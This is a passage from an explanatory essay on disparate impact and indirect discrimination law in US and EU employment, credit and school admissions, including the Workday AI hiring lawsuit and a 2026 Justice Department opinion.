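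A claim now has three steps. First, the claimant must identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon company showed that most cannery workers were non-white and most other employees were white. The Court said the workers also had to show which hiring practices had caused the imbalance.

The 80% threshold for adverse impact, known as the four-fifths rule, is a rough guide. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted it in guidelines in 1978. Under the certificate rule, the ratio of the Green hiring rate to the Blue rate is 22 ÷ 34, or 0.65, which would raise concern. To raise the ratio to 0.8 while filling the same 560 posts, the employer would have to hire 311 Blues and 249 Greens instead of 340 and 220.

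The rule can give odd results. If the employer hired 80% of Blues and 68% of Greens, the gap would still be 12 points, but the ratio would be 0.85, which passes. A small firm that hires three of ten Blues and two of ten Greens fails with a ratio of 0.67, although one more Green hire would make the rates equal. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap, and often look for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between 34% and 22% is about six standard deviations.

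If the claimant succeeds, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, gives the example of a requirement shown to predict who will perform well. If 80% of certified workers and 20% of uncertified workers succeed in the job, the Blue and Green employer has a strong defence. The statute does not specify how close the connection must be, so courts and agencies have argued over weaker predictors.

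The claimant can still win at the third step by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. In the earlier example of the biased examiners, a practical test that cost the same as the certificate might correctly pass all 1,200 skilled applicants. The employer could then choose at random among them, filling its 560 posts with skilled workers and hiring 28% of each group. If it refused to switch, it could lose the case even though the certificate is job-related. Cofone points out that equally accurate models can treat groups differently, which suggests that employers who use algorithms may often have such alternatives.

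### Why disparate impact does not require equal outcomes

A lack of parity of outcome starts a disparate impact case but does not decide it. An employer can lawfully keep a certificate requirement that produces a selection ratio of 0.65 if the certificate is job-related and nobody can identify an equally good alternative. In effect, the employer argues that the certificate belongs among the permitted variables.

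Title VII also states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Since 1991 it has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. An employer accused of disparate impact therefore can't set a lower pass mark for Greens.

Equal overall selection rates do not protect an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates did not excuse the exam, because Title VII protects each Black candidate who failed it. Parity of outcome is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to comply with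 the law.

### When the two duties collide

An employer may try to correct a disparity in a way that counts as disparate treatment. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned promotion exams that New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters. On the exam for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, having passed but lost their chance of promotion.

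The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that the city had acted because of race, and that it could do so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The pass rates clearly failed the four-fifths rule, but the city would have been liable only if the exam was not job-related or the city had refused an equally good alternative, and it lacked strong evidence of either.

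*Ricci* limits what employers can do after people have taken a test and are relying on the results. The Court said that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. A hiring algorithm's developer could use this distinction to defend comparing several models before choosing one. But the Court did not say how much weight a designer may give to a racial gap, and it left open whether disparate impact law is constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a separate opinion that the Court would eventually have to decide that question.

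### The challenge from the Justice Department

The Trump administration has tried to resolve the conflict by restricting disparate impact. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, an executive order of April 23, 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws. The order could change the agencies' priorities but not the statute.

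The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when it published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

The office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who can be sued over any disparity has reason to watch its racial totals and adjust its decisions to improve them. The government may not discriminate by race, and the office argues that the government also may not pressure employers to do so. The office would therefore use disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It proposes three changes.

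1. To establish business necessity, an employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related.
2. Claimants would have to show from the start of a case that the practice itself caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
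3. Claimants would have to prove that an alternative has a smaller disparate impact and serves the employer equally well, including on cost. If people could reasonably disagree about its cost or effectiveness, the employer would win.

The first change would make the largest difference to the Blue and Green employer. Suppose that 52% of certified workers and 50% of uncertified workers succeed. Requiring a certificate would exclude 70% of Greens and 40% of Blues while barely raising the success rate, but the employer could plausibly call the requirement helpful. The existing standard is much stricter. An employer whose selection process has an adverse impact is expected to validate it with a study, and the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one common type of study. The office considers this an excessive burden that encourages employers to avoid disparities by considering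 race.

The proposal fits poorly with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the kind of high-school diploma requirement that the office would presume to be job-related. The office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That history looks suspicious, but the Court accepted the finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate and still ruled against the company. Congress also said in the 1991 Act that it meant to preserve the ideas of job-relatedness and business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

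### Kim and Johnson's reply

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied in November 2026 with *Affirming the Constitutionality of Title VII Disparate Impact Doctrine*. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the office misdescribes how the doctrine works. They say that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also argue that Congress had the power to prohibit unjustified barriers to employment and that doing so does not conflict with equal protection.

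The law does not require proportionality. *Ricci* and *Teal* also weaken the claim that employers have to adopt quotas, since a quota would expose them to disparate treatment claims without protecting a faulty test from legal challenge. Employers may still feel some pressure to adjust their totals. The software vendors that Hertweck and colleagues mention, which treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint, seem to aim for the number itself. How often this leads them to prefer applicants because of race is a factual question, and the office supports its answer mainly with legal opinions.

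Suppose a vendor has two equally accurate models and chooses the one with the smaller racial gap. A defender of disparate impact can say that the vendor has removed an unnecessary barrier. The vendor's choice could be unlawful under the office's view, which treats even neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. Yet the office would keep the third step, in which an employer can lose for refusing an equally effective practice with a smaller racial effect. An employer that switches practices to avoid such a claim also acts partly because of racial outcomes, so the office has reduced the conflict between the two duties but not removed it.

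The opinion doesn't bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it doesn't amend Title VII or end disparate impact claims by private individuals or under state law. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court.

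In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the change followed in 2026. Under the changed rules, a lender still may not use postcodes in order to exclude a racial group. But a lender without that purpose does not have to show that postcodes predict repayment, even if the effect on the group is the same. Mortgage applicants can instead bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015.

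### Mobley v. Workday

Private claims matter especially for automated hiring, where rejected applicants can seldom find out why the software scored them as it did. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from the software company Workday. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. The court accepted that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent, although Workday did not hire anyone itself.

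In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the part of the case that concerns age, and more than 15,000 have done so. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover age claims, because the Constitution treats distinctions by age less strictly than those by race. But according to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants claim disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. The California court allowed the claims and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately.

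The case has since turned to whether the applicants can prove the first step. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of November 10, in which Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Workday says the case involves three different features, and that each employer decides whether to use them and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim, and that the data obtained for the case do not include applicants' ages.

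Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded with each feature on and off. Workday's point about separate employers is stronger. The pymetrics records show that combining positions can hide disparities, and combining employers with different rules could suggest a common practice where none exists. The court has not ruled on these arguments and has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

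### Must a whole group do badly?

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), a case about admission to four selective middle schools in Maryland. The schools are public, so the claim is under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause instead of Title VII. Since 1976 the Court has held that unequal effects alone do not violate this clause. The new case raises a converse question about whether people can prove that a neutral policy was meant to discriminate against them if their group as a whole still does well.

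The county began changing its admissions process after consultants in 2016 reported large racial disparities. The new process took account of poverty at applicants' schools and whether they already had classmates of similar ability. At one of the selective schools, the Asian American share of students offered places fell from 45.6% in the three years before the change to 31.5% in the three years after, according to the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The association, a group of parents, sued in 2020.

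During the pandemic, the county replaced this process with a lottery for students who scored well enough compared with peers at schools with similar poverty levels. The association says that to enter the lottery for the science programme, students from the wealthiest schools had to score at the 93rd percentile districtwide in mathematics, while those from the poorest schools only had to reach the 60th. Many Asian American students attend the wealthier schools.

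In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the Montgomery County Board of Education replies that the lottery ignores race and that officials introduced it because the pandemic made the old exam impractical. In the lottery's first year, the Asian American share of places fell at two of the four schools and rose at the other two. At all four, it exceeded the Asian American share of applicants. The lower courts dismissed the case, and the appeals court relied on the lack of a disparate impact.

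One test of parity of outcome compares a group's share of places with its share of applicants, but it can miss deliberate discrimination. Suppose a school has 1,000 Blue and 1,000 Green applicants and would admit 340 Blues and 220 Greens. Officials who want fewer Blues change the criteria, and the school admits 300 Blues and 260 Greens instead. By this test, Blues have suffered no disparate impact, because they are half of the applicants and 54% of those admitted, even though officials deliberately reduced the number admitted by 40.

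Comparing admissions before and after the change would detect the loss, but would require assuming that the old criteria were fair. If the old exam had exaggerated Blues' ability, correcting it would also have reduced the number of Blues admitted. Comparing individuals also requires a judgement, about which variables are permitted. In Montgomery County, a student at the 80th percentile might qualify for the lottery at a poor school but not at a rich one. Students of different races with the same score at the same school have the same chance, so the lottery satisfies parity of treatment if both score and school are permitted variables. It may fail if only the score is permitted, because students with the same score attend different schools.

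The association argues that equal protection belongs to individuals, so a person should not have to show that enough other members of their race were harmed too. It says the appeals court's rule lets officials aim for a racial balance through proxies and then use that balance as a defence. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a claimant must show harm to the group as a whole. In a New York case, one court allowed a claim to continue because the policy still excluded some individuals, even though the number of Asian Americans admitted had risen in some years.

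The board replies that all of these courts require both discriminatory intent and some discriminatory effect. It adds that the association would lose anyway, because nothing in its complaint suggests that officials chose the lottery to reduce the number of Asian American students. The Supreme Court limited the case to whether challengers must show an aggregate disparate impact relative to their group's share of applicants, so it does not have to decide whether the county discriminated. A ruling for the parents could revive their lawsuit, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026).

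The association seems right that a group's overall success cannot prove that officials had no discriminatory purpose. But a ruling in its favour would not make selection rates irrelevant, since a large gap can be evidence of intent. It also would not directly change Title VII, where Congress made a disparity the first step of a separate kind of claim.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

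European Union law has a similar division. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral criterion that puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it. EU law has no general equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

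Direct discrimination does not require intent to harm. In the *Dekker* case (1990), a Dutch employer rejected a pregnant applicant because its insurer would not cover her leave. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused work because of pregnancy. It also held that the employer's financial reason was no defence. A variable that applies only to one group can therefore count as the protected attribute itself. The certificate would not count, because members of both groups hold it.

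Unequal treatment of neighbourhoods can be hard to classify as direct or indirect discrimination, as the *CHEZ* case (2015) shows. A Bulgarian electricity company put meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice said this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination, which the company would have to justify. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could also complain, because she had suffered the same disadvantage.

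European law can forbid the use of a protected attribute even when it improves predictions. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers use accurate statistics to set different premiums for men and women. A car insurer can still charge by distance driven, even if men drive farther on average, provided it can justify any resulting disadvantage.

Under European law, an employer can justify a criterion that would otherwise be indirectly discriminatory by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Necessity depends partly on whether a less harmful method would work. If a practical test would serve the Blue and Green employer as well as the certificate, the employer has to explain why it still needs the certificate. In the United States, the claimant has to prove that the alternative is as good. The European test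 is also much stricter than asking whether a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful".

Like American law, European law restricts attempts to equalise outcomes directly. The Court of Justice has allowed public employers to prefer women over equally qualified men in jobs where women are underrepresented, but only if the preference is not automatic and the employer considers each candidate individually. It has rejected preferences for less qualified women. If Greens were women and Blues were men, the equalised rule would probably fail, because it favours every certified Green without considering the individual Blues competing with them.

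In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, found that the delivery company Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking riders was indirectly discriminatory. The algorithm ranked riders partly by how reliably they worked the shifts they had booked, and higher-ranked riders could book future shifts earlier. It penalised riders who missed a shift or cancelled late, whatever their reason, and the court found that this put riders who took part in strikes at a disadvantage. The rule was unfair because it treated all absences alike, when the company could have distinguished between a strike and a rider simply failing to turn up. The case concerned access to shifts rather than recruitment, but a hiring system that penalises every gap in a CV raises a similar problem.

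European claimants may have trouble proving a disparity, because many employers do not record applicants' ethnic origin. The Court of Justice has partly addressed employers' secrecy. In *Danfoss* (1989), it held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired or why, but that a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything. An employer would therefore take a legal risk by relying on software whose decisions it cannot explain, although an applicant would still need other evidence of discrimination.
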